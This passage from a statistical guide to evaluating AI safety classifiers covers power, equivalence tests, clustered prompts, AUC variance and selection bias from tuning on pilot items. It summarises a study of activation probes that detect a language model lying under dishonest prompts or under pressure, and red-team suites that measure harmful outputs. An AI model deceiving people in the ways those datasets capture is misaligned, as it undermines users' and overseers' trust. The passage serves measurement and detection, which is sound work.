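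A team that takes such a result at face value may plan a follow-up that is much too small. For a gap of 0.093, the power calculation gives about 53 items per class, hardly more than in the pilot. If the true gap is 0.05, a follow-up of that size would have a power of about 30%. The team would probably fail to replicate its finding and might wrongly conclude that the new classifier had no advantage.

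The distortion shrinks as power rises. With 203 items per class and 80% power, the statistically significant gaps would average 0.056. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues as showing low power and exaggerated effects on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Picking the best of many variants exaggerates the result further.

It is safest to base a power calculation on the size of improvement that would be worth having. Power computed from the observed gap adds no information to the p-value, because it can be calculated from the p-value. Kotawala uses observed gaps, but only to calculate how many items a benchmark would need to detect gaps of that size, not to argue that a particular ranking is right or wrong.

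### As good as another classifier

A team hoping to replace an expensive language model judge with a cheap probe cannot conclude that the probe is as good just because a comparison on 100 items finds no significant difference. The example above had a p-value of 0.17 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.12, which is consistent with no difference but also with one that would matter a great deal.

Hanley and McNeil warned that a small study can easily miss a real difference. Even when a study is large enough to detect a given difference, a non-significant result does not by itself rule that difference out, though Hanley and McNeil considered that conclusion reasonable. Suppose a team tests 203 items per class, which gives 80% power to detect a gap of 0.05, and observes a gap of 0.03. The result is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.065, so a true gap of 0.05 remains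 plausible.

In an equivalence test, the team must show that any difference is small, rather than that a difference exists. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against the probe being worse by at least the margin and one against it being better by at least the margin. If both reject at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence within the margin. Both tests reject when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

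If two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.85 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in a balanced pilot is 0.039. The 90% interval extends 0.064 either side of the observed difference, so a pilot of this size could not establish equivalence within 0.05 even if the two observed AUCs were identical. If there is truly no difference, establishing equivalence with 80% power takes about 260 items per class for a margin of 0.05 and about 1,600 for a margin of 0.02.

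Claims of equivalence seldom come with such a test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly only under the first method and 8.5% only under the second. The required sample size depends on these disagreements, which can be common even when overall accuracies are close.

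Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give 80% power to show equivalence within 2 points at this rate of disagreement. That number seems too low, because the formula allows for a 20% chance of failure in only one of the two tests, and both must succeed. If there is truly no difference, each test fails about 20% of the time, so the actual power is about 60%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

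*CG-Probes* makes a careful claim from a small test. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built probes that score cancer patients' questions for medical and psychological urgency. Their main test set had 90 real queries, each graded by two oncologists, and the paired comparison used 89 of them. They measured agreement with the oncologists' grades using quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

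The probes scored 0.02 higher than a 20-billion-parameter guard model for medical urgency and 0.05 higher for psychological urgency. They scored 0.06 and 0.08 lower, respectively, than a larger open-weight model. None of these differences was significant. Řeháček and colleagues call the probes competitive rather than equivalent because their test supports equivalence only within a margin of 0.18.

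A margin of 0.18 is very wide on this scale. The medical urgency probe had a kappa of 0.65, and the two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78. That gap of 0.13 would be smaller than the margin, as would the gap of 0.15 for psychological urgency (0.81 against 0.96). The probes may also look better than they are because the team chose the probes' configurations using the same real queries.

The 0.18 also appears to be the tightest margin the data could support, rather than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. They rule out larger differences but do not show that the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. In one of its replications, with a sample of 33, the estimated effect was close to zero but the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper classifies that result as inconclusive. The *CG-Probes* result is more informative,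 but a hospital would still need to decide whether it could accept a loss of up to 0.18.

Often a team only needs to know that the cheaper classifier is not much worse. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a non-inferiority test for this purpose, a single one-sided test against a stated margin. With the assumptions above and a margin of 0.05, the test needs about 187 items per class instead of 260. When the formulas' assumptions look doubtful, the power of significance and equivalence tests can be estimated by simulation, as *Ready to ROC?* explains.

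### Small changes in rare errors

The sample sizes are much larger when the errors are rare. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur calculated whether eight public test suites could detect a halving of a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. These are rates at which models produce harmful outputs, not error rates of classifiers, and Kaur assumed the 1% instead of measuring it. Power ranged from 15% to 59%:

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
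|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The two ends of this range are only rough comparisons, because XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures for HarmBench and AdvBench are more relevant because their prompts are designed to elicit harmful outputs. For 80% power, each model would need about 3,679 prompts in a one-sided test or 4,670 in a two-sided one.

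A suite that is too small to detect a difference between two models can still be large enough for the easier task of putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, and Kaur does not conclude that these suites are useless. For example, if none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%.

How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator initially thinks the two rates are equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would need 915 clean prompts to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, but 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

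Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale at a 1% harm rate. This is correct but easy to misread. Among 520 prompts, a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average and a rate of 0.5% between two and three, so even a single failure favours the lower rate, though less strongly than none would. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

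The same calculation applies to false alarms. To show that a new classifier has halved the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team would need about 3,679 harmless items for each classifier in a one-sided test with separate samples. Testing both classifiers on the same items would reduce this to about 1,300 if the new classifier raised false alarms only on items where the old one did too. If their mistakes were unrelated, using the same items would barely reduce the number needed for each classifier.

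A pilot with 50 harmless items has practically no chance of detecting a drop in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the old classifier would raise 0.5 false alarms on those items and the new one 0.25. The exact one-sided McNemar test needs at least five disagreements between the classifiers, all in the same direction, to give a significant result. The pilot has a better chance of detecting an improvement in a first filter with a high false-alarm rate. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% takes about 155 harmless items per classifier in a one-sided test with separate samples, and 50 items per classifier would give about 40% power.

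## Paraphrases, shared sources and repeated runs

Every standard error and sample size so far assumes that the items are independent. Pilot sets often break this assumption, because making five versions of one prompt is much quicker than writing five new prompts. A team might paraphrase each seed prompt with a language model, take several turns from one conversation, or sample several responses to the same request. Even items with nothing else in common may have the same author, human or model, whose habits make them similarly easy or hard to classify. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, takes its 1,249 test cases from 152 recorded agent runs, about eight per run.

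### The design effect

Suppose a test set has m versions of each seed prompt, and the classifier's result on a single item has variance σ². The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one seed are, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The sum of the m results from one seed has this variance:

m × σ² + m(m − 1) × ρσ²

Independent items would give only m × σ². The rest comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items that share a seed. Dividing the whole expression by m × σ² gives the design effect, the factor by which the relationships inflate the variance:

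Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Effective sample size = number of items ÷ design effect

With 20 seed prompts, 5 paraphrases of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 items provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times what the usual formula gives.

Adding more paraphrases per seed barely increases the effective sample size. Fifty per seed would make 1,000 items with an effective sample size of 39, and the limit with any number of paraphrases is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. Adding twenty new seeds with five paraphrases each would raise it to 67.

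A team can measure the effect in its own results by averaging within seeds. Suppose the 50 harmful items are five paraphrases of each of ten seeds, and the classifier catches 40 of them: all five versions of six seeds, four versions of two seeds, two versions of one seed and none of the last. The ordinary standard error of the detection rate is 5.7 percentage points. The standard error calculated from the ten seed averages is almost 11 points, so the 50 items give about as much precision as 14 independent ones.

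Related items also weaken the evidence from a clean result. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 50 independent harmless items, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 5.8%. If those items are five paraphrases of each of ten seeds and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 17 and the bound rises to roughly 16%. Kaur's calculations for clean red-team results likewise require approximately independent prompts.

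### Evidence from mathematics and coding benchmarks

How large is ρ in real evaluations? Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks whose problems have known sources. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, for example by changing the numbers. Qiu had one small language model answer the problems repeatedly, then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. The score was the average share of correct answers:

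| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula uses the number of problems and doesn't account for templates. With ten templates, the interval contained the true score only about half the time.

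Qiu also tested whether a team could predict this loss in advance. A pilot on 15 other questions gave a median ρ of 0.74. For ten templates, the design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, which predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.5. The 100-template sets used up a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than sets drawn from an unlimited supply would. After allowing for this, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49, against a measured 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

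A team that wants to generalize beyond its own list of seeds can use the simpler formula. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, coverage on the sets with repeated templates rose to between 93% and 98%. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the team reuses the ρ it estimates.

Sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems, whose median ρ was 0.034. Forty tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave 9.0. Qiu estimated that the two-repository set was as precise as about 26 random tasks. The results of ten randomly chosen systems predicted the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at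 least two repositories. The results of three systems predicted it nearly as well. But ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so such a prediction is useful for planning but may be wrong for any particular system.

Both benchmarks measure capability by accuracy. Detection and false-alarm rates are also averages of right and wrong results, so the same arithmetic applies to them, but the values of ρ do not carry over. Qiu's data do not show whether a guard model's results are as consistent across paraphrases of a harmful request as a small model's are across variants of a mathematics problem, and Qiu warns against using one model's ρ to plan the evaluation of another. The correction may also fail for scores that are not simple averages. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the widened intervals had coverage of only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.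 The correction would also need to be tested for the AUC before being used there.

A team also has to decide what counts as a source. Qiu grouped the problems of a third benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty. The problems within a group had no common source, although the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. The variation came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulties between draws, and fixing the mix raised the coverage of ordinary intervals from 58% to 99%. Similarly, a safety team that fixes the number of items in each harm category should not treat the categories as sources.

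*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to infer groups of related prompts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, when nobody recorded the sources. The method assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group, which may be too strict. Keeping a source label for each item is easier and more reliable.

### Too few sources to resample

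A bootstrap that resamples whole sources needs enough of them to estimate how much they differ. On GSM-Symbolic, its coverage fell to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample was identical and the interval had no width. The ordinary interval still had 83% coverage with one repository.

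Even 20 sources can be too few when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a safety pilot with 20 paired items. A standard test for a difference in harmful compliance gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap over items gave 0.18. The paper attributes the gap to a few resamples that had almost no variation in compliance, and keeps 0.025 as its main result. That explanation is plausible, but the result depends so much on the method that more items are needed to confirm it.

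A team with only a few sources therefore has to estimate ρ from other data. If it has already run other classifiers on a larger set with the same kinds of sources, it can use the item-by-item results from those runs.

### Related items and the AUC

The AUC compares harmful items with harmless ones, so it matters whether related items belong to the same class or to opposite classes. Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to cover both cases in 1997. *R/doAUCcluster.R*, a function for the statistics language R, implements the calculation:

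1. For each harmful item, take its row average (the share of harmless items it outscores) and subtract the AUC. Add up the results for each source to get X.
2. Do the same with the column averages of the harmless items to get Y for each source.
3. With M harmful and N harmless items in all, combine the sums over sources:

Variance ≈ (sum of X²) ÷ M² + (sum of Y²) ÷ N² + 2 × (sum of X × Y) ÷ (M × N)

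The full formula also multiplies each term by a small-sample correction. If no two items share a source, X × Y is always zero and the result is DeLong's variance.

Paraphrases within one class increase the variance. If a classifier labels one harmful paraphrase correctly, it probably labels the others correctly too, so their deviations add up in the sum X instead of cancelling, which increases X².

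A harmful and a harmless version of the same prompt can have the opposite effect. Suppose both are about explosives, and the classifier scores anything about explosives highly. The harmful version then outscores more harmless items than usual, so X is positive. Fewer harmful items than usual outscore the harmless version, so Y is negative. Their product is negative, which lowers the variance. If such a topic happens to be common in the sample, it raises the scores in both classes, so much of its effect on the AUC cancels.

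In the six-item example from the first section, the harmful items were A, B and C and the harmless ones x, y and z, each group listed from highest score to lowest. With independent items, the standard error was 0.16. If the items came from three sources as the pairs A–x, B–y and C–z, it would be 0.11. If the pairs were A–z, B–y and C–x, matching high scores in one class with low scores in the other, it would be 0.22. Three sources are far too few for a reliable estimate, but these two kinds of pairing shift the standard error in the same directions in larger samples.

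For the running example, with a true AUC of 0.85, the composition of the test set matters a great deal. These standard errors assume normal scores with equal spread in both classes and a correlation of 0.5 between the scores of any two items from the same source:

| Composition of the 50 harmful and 50 harmless items | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless version of each prompt | 0.031 |
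| 100 unrelated items | 0.038 |
| 10 seeds, each with five harmful and five harmless versions | 0.038 |
| 10 harmful seeds and 10 harmless seeds, each with five paraphrases | 0.063 |

The 50 matched pairs are about as informative as 75 harmful and 75 harmless items that are unrelated to each other. Using paraphrases of separate seeds widens the logit interval for an observed AUC of 0.85 from 0.76–0.91 to about 0.68–0.94. In the third row, the gain from matching roughly offsets the loss from paraphrasing, but only because the assumed source effect is equally strong in both classes.

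In real data, the term with X × Y can be positive or negative. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's example, in which two readers rated scans of the same 65 arteries from 36 patients. The term raised the variance by about 9% for one reader and lowered it by 1% for the other. A team therefore has to recalculate it for each classifier.

Simulations by Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, suggest that ignoring the relationships between items does little harm when sources contribute to both classes at random. With 80 items from 20 families and strongly correlated scores, DeLong's intervals had coverage of about 92.5% and Obuchowski's about 93.5%. Ignoring the relationships mattered more in their real data, where they predicted high blood pressure at 3,143 visits by 966 people from 319 families,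 with an AUC of 0.76. The interval was 0.74 to 0.77 when they treated visits as independent, 0.73 to 0.78 when they grouped them by person, and 0.72 to 0.79 when they also grouped them by family. Prompts can be nested in the same way, with paraphrases under seeds and seeds under a common template or author. Grouping only the paraphrases would then leave the interval too narrow.

To compare two classifiers, a team can use the paired bootstrap from the previous section but resample whole sources instead of individual items. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this with patients.

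### What matched pairs measure

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested activation probes for five language models on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. For the weakest probe, which had an AUC of 0.70, resampling whole pairs gave an interval of 0.65 to 0.76, while the Hanley-McNeil formula for 70 unrelated items in each class gives 0.61 to 0.79. Across the five probes, Schwarz's intervals were 15 to 35% narrower than the formula's. Matching should narrow the intervals, though some of the difference may come from the shapes of the score distributions.

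The weakest probe ranked 58 of the 70 pairs correctly, or 83%, which looks much better than its AUC of 0.70. The AUC compares each harmful request with all 70 harmless ones, while the 83% compares it only with its own partner, which removes the effect of topic. Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, relate the two measures for normal scores with equal spread. If the AUC over all items is Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC within sources is:

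Φ(d ÷ √(1 − ρ))

For an AUC of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.5 between partners' scores, this gives 0.93. Reporting 0.93 as the AUC would overstate how well a single threshold can work, because a deployed classifier scores each request without its matching partner. Schwarz's weakest probe, at a threshold set on other data, flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

### Repeated runs and training seeds

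Several responses to one prompt are related items too, so the design effect applies to them. With S prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the average result splits into two parts:

Variance = ρσ² ÷ S + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ (S × m)

The part with ρ reflects differences between prompts, and only new prompts reduce it. The other part reflects random variation between responses to the same prompt, and either new prompts or more responses per prompt reduce it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends averaging several answers per question to reduce this random variation. The article summarizes Miller's guide, including its advice to cluster standard errors.

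For many safety classifiers, repeated runs add no information, because a guard model or probe with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences. Results can vary randomly between runs when a prompted language model reasons before giving its verdict, or when the classifier judges freshly sampled responses.

Suppose run-to-run randomness accounts for half of the score variance within each class, and a single run has a true AUC of 0.85. Running the pilot five times and averaging the five AUCs lowers the standard error from 0.038 to 0.028. More runs cannot lower it below 0.025. Averaging each item's five *scores* before computing the AUC would instead raise the true AUC to about 0.91, but that figure applies only if the deployed system will also average five runs.

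Training also adds variation, because retraining a probe or guard model from a different random seed produces a slightly different classifier. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which studies harmful representations that persist after safety training, resamples both training runs and prompts. It notes that an interval from resampling prompts on a single run describes only that run. That is the right interval for a team that will deploy the classifier it tested, but a claim about a training method needs several runs.

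Suppose the AUC varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the standard error from items is 0.039. If the two are unrelated, the total standard error for one seed is √(0.039² + 0.02²), or 0.044. Averaging over five seeds on the same 100 items lowers it only to 0.040. A result such as "0.85 ± 0.01 over five seeds" therefore leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of items.

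The best use of a budget depends on which source of variation is largest. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates separate standard deviations for the data recipe, the base model and the post-training seed, then calculates how many base models and seeds would bring the standard error down to 2 points or 1 point. Similarly, according to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, once one radiologist has read 20 cases, having a second radiologist read the same cases is more informative than having the first read 20 more. That makes sense for a study of radiologists in general, but a team testing the one classifier it plans to deploy should spend its budget on new, unrelated items.

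## Training or tuning the classifier on the pilot items

The running example assumes that the team finished building its classifier before it saw the pilot items. In practice, a team with a hundred labelled items may also use them to choose which layer of the language model to probe, compare prompt wordings, set the threshold, or train the probe. If the team reports the classifier's score on the same items, that score tends to be too high, and none of the intervals in the previous sections corrects for this.

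### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a team trains a probe on each of 20 layers, and all 20 probes have a true AUC of 0.85. Each observed AUC is 0.85 plus a sampling error, with a standard error of 0.039. The largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so on average the best probe will show:

0.85 + 1.87 × 0.039 = 0.92

The choice gained nothing, because every layer was equally good.

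The errors would be correlated, since all the probes score the same items. If the correlation is 0.8, the part of the error that differs between probes has a standard deviation of only 0.039 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.017, and the best probe will show about 0.88.

| Variants tried | Average best AUC, independent errors | Average best AUC, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
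| 10 | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.883 |

*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that this optimism can be significant when a team tries many configurations on fewer than a few hundred samples. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a chemistry paper, notes that it may be negligible when a team compares only a few stable models. The table is consistent with both.

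Selecting the variant with the highest AUC also makes its confidence interval less reliable. A 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true AUC. With 20 independent variants, the chance that the selected variant's interval does so is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

When variants differ in quality, as they usually do, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true AUCs of the 20 layers vary around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8. On average, the winner's measured AUC will be about 0.915 and its true AUC about 0.898. The team was right to choose it, but should not report 0.915 as its performance. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* gives the same advice. It compared 124 classifier results on the same data and found that reporting only the best one produced a considerable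 optimistic bias.

### Choosing a probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give two estimates of how much a better choice of probe can improve deception detection, only one of which avoids this bias. They trained probes on the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B while it processed simple factual statements under an honest or a dishonest system prompt. Each pair of prompts produces a different probe. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, along with many more general pairs, and tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses.

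| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard prompt pair from earlier work | 0.689 | |
| Universal | Best average on 150 held-out items | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best for each dataset | Highest AUC on the dataset itself | 0.797 | +0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues took the 150 items from three of the ten datasets and never reused them for evaluation, so the gain of 0.032 is free of selection bias. For the third row, they ran all the deception-type probes on each dataset and kept the best result. They call this a post-hoc oracle analysis and treat 0.108 as a ceiling. It doesn't show how much a team would gain if it had to choose the probe before seeing the labels. The difference between 0.032 and 0.108 therefore comes partly from using specialized probes and partly from choosing them after seeing the results.

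Choosing the best probe in hindsight can make it look better than it is. Several of the datasets have around 200 items, which gives a standard error of about 0.039 at an AUC of 0.6. With that standard error, the best of 16 equally good probes would appear to beat the average by about 0.03 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and by about 0.05 if the correlation were 0.5. The probes' scores had an average correlation of 0.85 within one group of similar probes and 0.53 to 0.59 within two others, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference of 0.108.

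One dataset, in which the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, accounts for almost a third of the average gain. The AUC on this dataset rose from 0.374 to 0.697, far more than selection could produce. But much of that improvement came from replacing a baseline probe that did worse than chance. Reversing that probe's scores would have given an AUC of 0.626.

In the first of two further tests, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 deception types, so they knew in advance which probe matched each dataset. The matching probe ranked among the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 (p = 0.08 by a simple sign test). These results support the idea that matching helps. However, the researchers created the deceptive responses by instructing the model to do what the matching probe's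 training prompt described, although in different words. Unrequested deception may be harder to match. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the probes did well on several of these datasets, which suggests that the probes partly detect a general intent to deceive.

In the second test, Natarajan and colleagues split each original dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and checked its rank on the other, repeating this with ten random splits. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. The rankings are therefore fairly stable, but they do not report the chosen probe's average AUC gain on the second halves, which a team would need. Stability also varied between datasets. On one where the model doubles down on a lie, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so the reported improvement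 there, from 0.565 to 0.727, is more doubtful than most.

The paper's caption for the main results says that the synthetic experiments confirm the ceiling is achievable in advance. The abstract says that they "suggest" it, which fits the evidence better.

### Thresholds set on the test items

Detection and false-alarm rates have the same bias when a team picks its threshold on the test items. Teams often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. That choice partly reflects chance variation in the sample.

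Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias with real data. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as the whole population, in which the best cutoff on the questionnaire was 8. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies of each size and picked the cutoff with the highest Youden's index in each one:

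| Participants | Range of chosen cutoffs | Detection rate overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

The false-alarm rate stayed within 1 point of its true value on average. When every simulated study used the preset cutoff of 8, neither rate had a noticeable bias. About 10% of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 contained around ten cases. A pilot with 50 harmful items should have less bias in its detection rate, though the amount will depend on the score distributions.

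Some teams set the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring harmful item so that the classifier misses nothing. If the test set has 100 harmful items, the classifier then catches all 100 by construction, however poor it is. A new harmful item from the same source is as likely as any of those 100 to score lowest of the 101, so the miss rate on new items averages 1/101, or about 1%. It may be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as the zero-count bound for false alarms. With 50 harmful items, these figures are 2% and 5.8%.

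In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guardrail classifiers on one safety dataset and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated text about social groups. They used the same 200 records to choose two thresholds for each classifier and to report performance at those thresholds. One threshold maximized Youden's index, and the other, which they called "pessimistic", was the lowest score given to a harmful record. The pessimistic threshold catches every harmful record in the set by construction, so its perfect detection rates are not evidence about new items. Kezins and colleagues correctly describe the zero-miss guarantee as applying to the observed dataset.

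They also scored 10,000 harmful records, and the lowest scores show that the guarantee does not extend beyond the original sample:

| Classifier built on | Pessimistic threshold | False alarms out of 100 | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.13 | 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 3 | 0.003 |

If the original 100 harmful records were a random sample of the 10,000, about 100 of the others should score below each threshold. Kezins and colleagues do not report how many did. The Llama classifier's result is the easiest to misread, because its two thresholds were the same and it appeared to catch every harmful record with only three false alarms. Its AUC of 0.994 does not have this problem, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

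The same thing happens with false alarms. Suppose a team lowers its threshold as far as it can while flagging only one of 50 harmless items. The threshold then sits just above the second-highest harmless score. A new harmless item has a 2/51 chance of scoring higher than that, so the expected false-alarm rate is 3.9%, about twice the 2% measured in the pilot.

A team can avoid the bias by setting the threshold on items outside the pilot. If it has no other items, it can report the results at every threshold, not just the best one, as Levis and colleagues recommend.

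### Training on the pilot set

A team with no other labelled data may have to train its probe on the pilot items. Testing the probe on those same items would not show how well it classifies new ones, since a probe with thousands of input features can usually separate 100 training items perfectly even if the labels are random.

The simplest remedy is a single split, in which the team trains on 25 harmful and 25 harmless items and tests on the rest. None of the test items were used in training, so the ordinary intervals apply to that probe. But testing on 50 items instead of all 100 raises the standard error at an AUC of 0.85 from 0.039 to 0.056, and the probe is trained on only 50 items. Training on 80 items instead leaves ten of each class for testing and raises the standard error to 0.090.

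Cross-validation uses every item for both training and testing. In the five-fold version, the team divides the items into five groups, trains the classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats with a different group held out until it has scored every item. Paraphrases of the same prompt must stay in the same group, or the classifier will be tested on near-copies of its training items.

The team can then pool all 100 scores and compute one AUC, or compute an AUC within each group and average the five results. Pooling compares scores from different probes, and one probe's scores may be higher than another's for reasons unrelated to the items.

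The problem is most severe in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each group contains a single item and pooling is the only option. Removing a harmful item from a balanced set of 100 leaves 49 harmful items out of 99, while removing a harmless one leaves 50 out of 99. Many classifiers lean towards the average of their training labels, which slightly lowers the scores of held-out harmful items relative to harmless ones. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) tested this on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5. Logistic regression, a common choice for activation probes, averaged 0.23. A rule that ignored the held-out item and returned the negative of the average training label could produce a perfect AUC of 1.

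Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had earlier found that this type of bias is larger and more frequent for the AUC than for the error rate. It matters most when the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues repeated two published medical analyses with logistic regression, and correcting the bias raised the median AUC only from 0.692 to 0.697 in one and from 0.817 to 0.833 in the other.

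The bias may also depend on the number of inputs. In simulated samples of 30 items, *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) found a significant downward bias for a linear classifier with 10 inputs but not with 1,000. An activation probe usually has thousands of inputs, so it may be fairly safe. The bias is a greater concern if a team first compresses the activations to a few dimensions, because it grew when Austin and colleagues reduced their data to two.

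Keeping the class balance identical in every training set removes this bias. A balanced pilot can do this with five groups of ten harmful and ten harmless items each. For leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues also remove one training item of the opposite class each time. Computing the AUC within each group and then averaging also avoids comparing scores across probes. Montoya Perez and colleagues warn that averaging can give high variance in small datasets, but in a balanced pilot the smaller groups add little variance. If the five results were independent, the standard error of their average would be about 0.040. With only five harmful items, each group would contain just one.

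### Leave-pair-out and nested cross-validation

Leave-pair-out cross-validation removes one harmful and one harmless item, trains the probe on the other 98, and scores the two removed items. The AUC is the share of all 2,500 pairs in which the harmful item scores higher. Both scores in a pair always come from the same probe, and the training set is balanced. In the simulations by Montoya Perez and colleagues, the estimate was almost unbiased, apart from a small loss because each training set is slightly smaller than the full one.

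The method does not produce a single ranking of the items, so it cannot give a ROC curve or detection rates. The tournament version compares every pair, including pairs from the same class, and ranks each item by its number of wins. The paper leaves confidence intervals for both versions as an open problem. Applying DeLong's formula to cross-validated scores wrongly treats them as if they came from one fixed classifier.

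None of these methods removes the bias from choosing a layer by its cross-validated score. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the classes. They tuned a support vector machine classifier to minimize its leave-one-out error. The true error rate was 50%, but the estimate for the tuned classifier was below 30% in 38% of the datasets.

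Their solution is nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each round. With five groups and 20 layers, it works like this:

1. Set one group of 20 items aside.
2. Use ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other 80 items to choose the best layer.
3. Train a probe for that layer on all 80 items and test it on the 20.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five AUCs.

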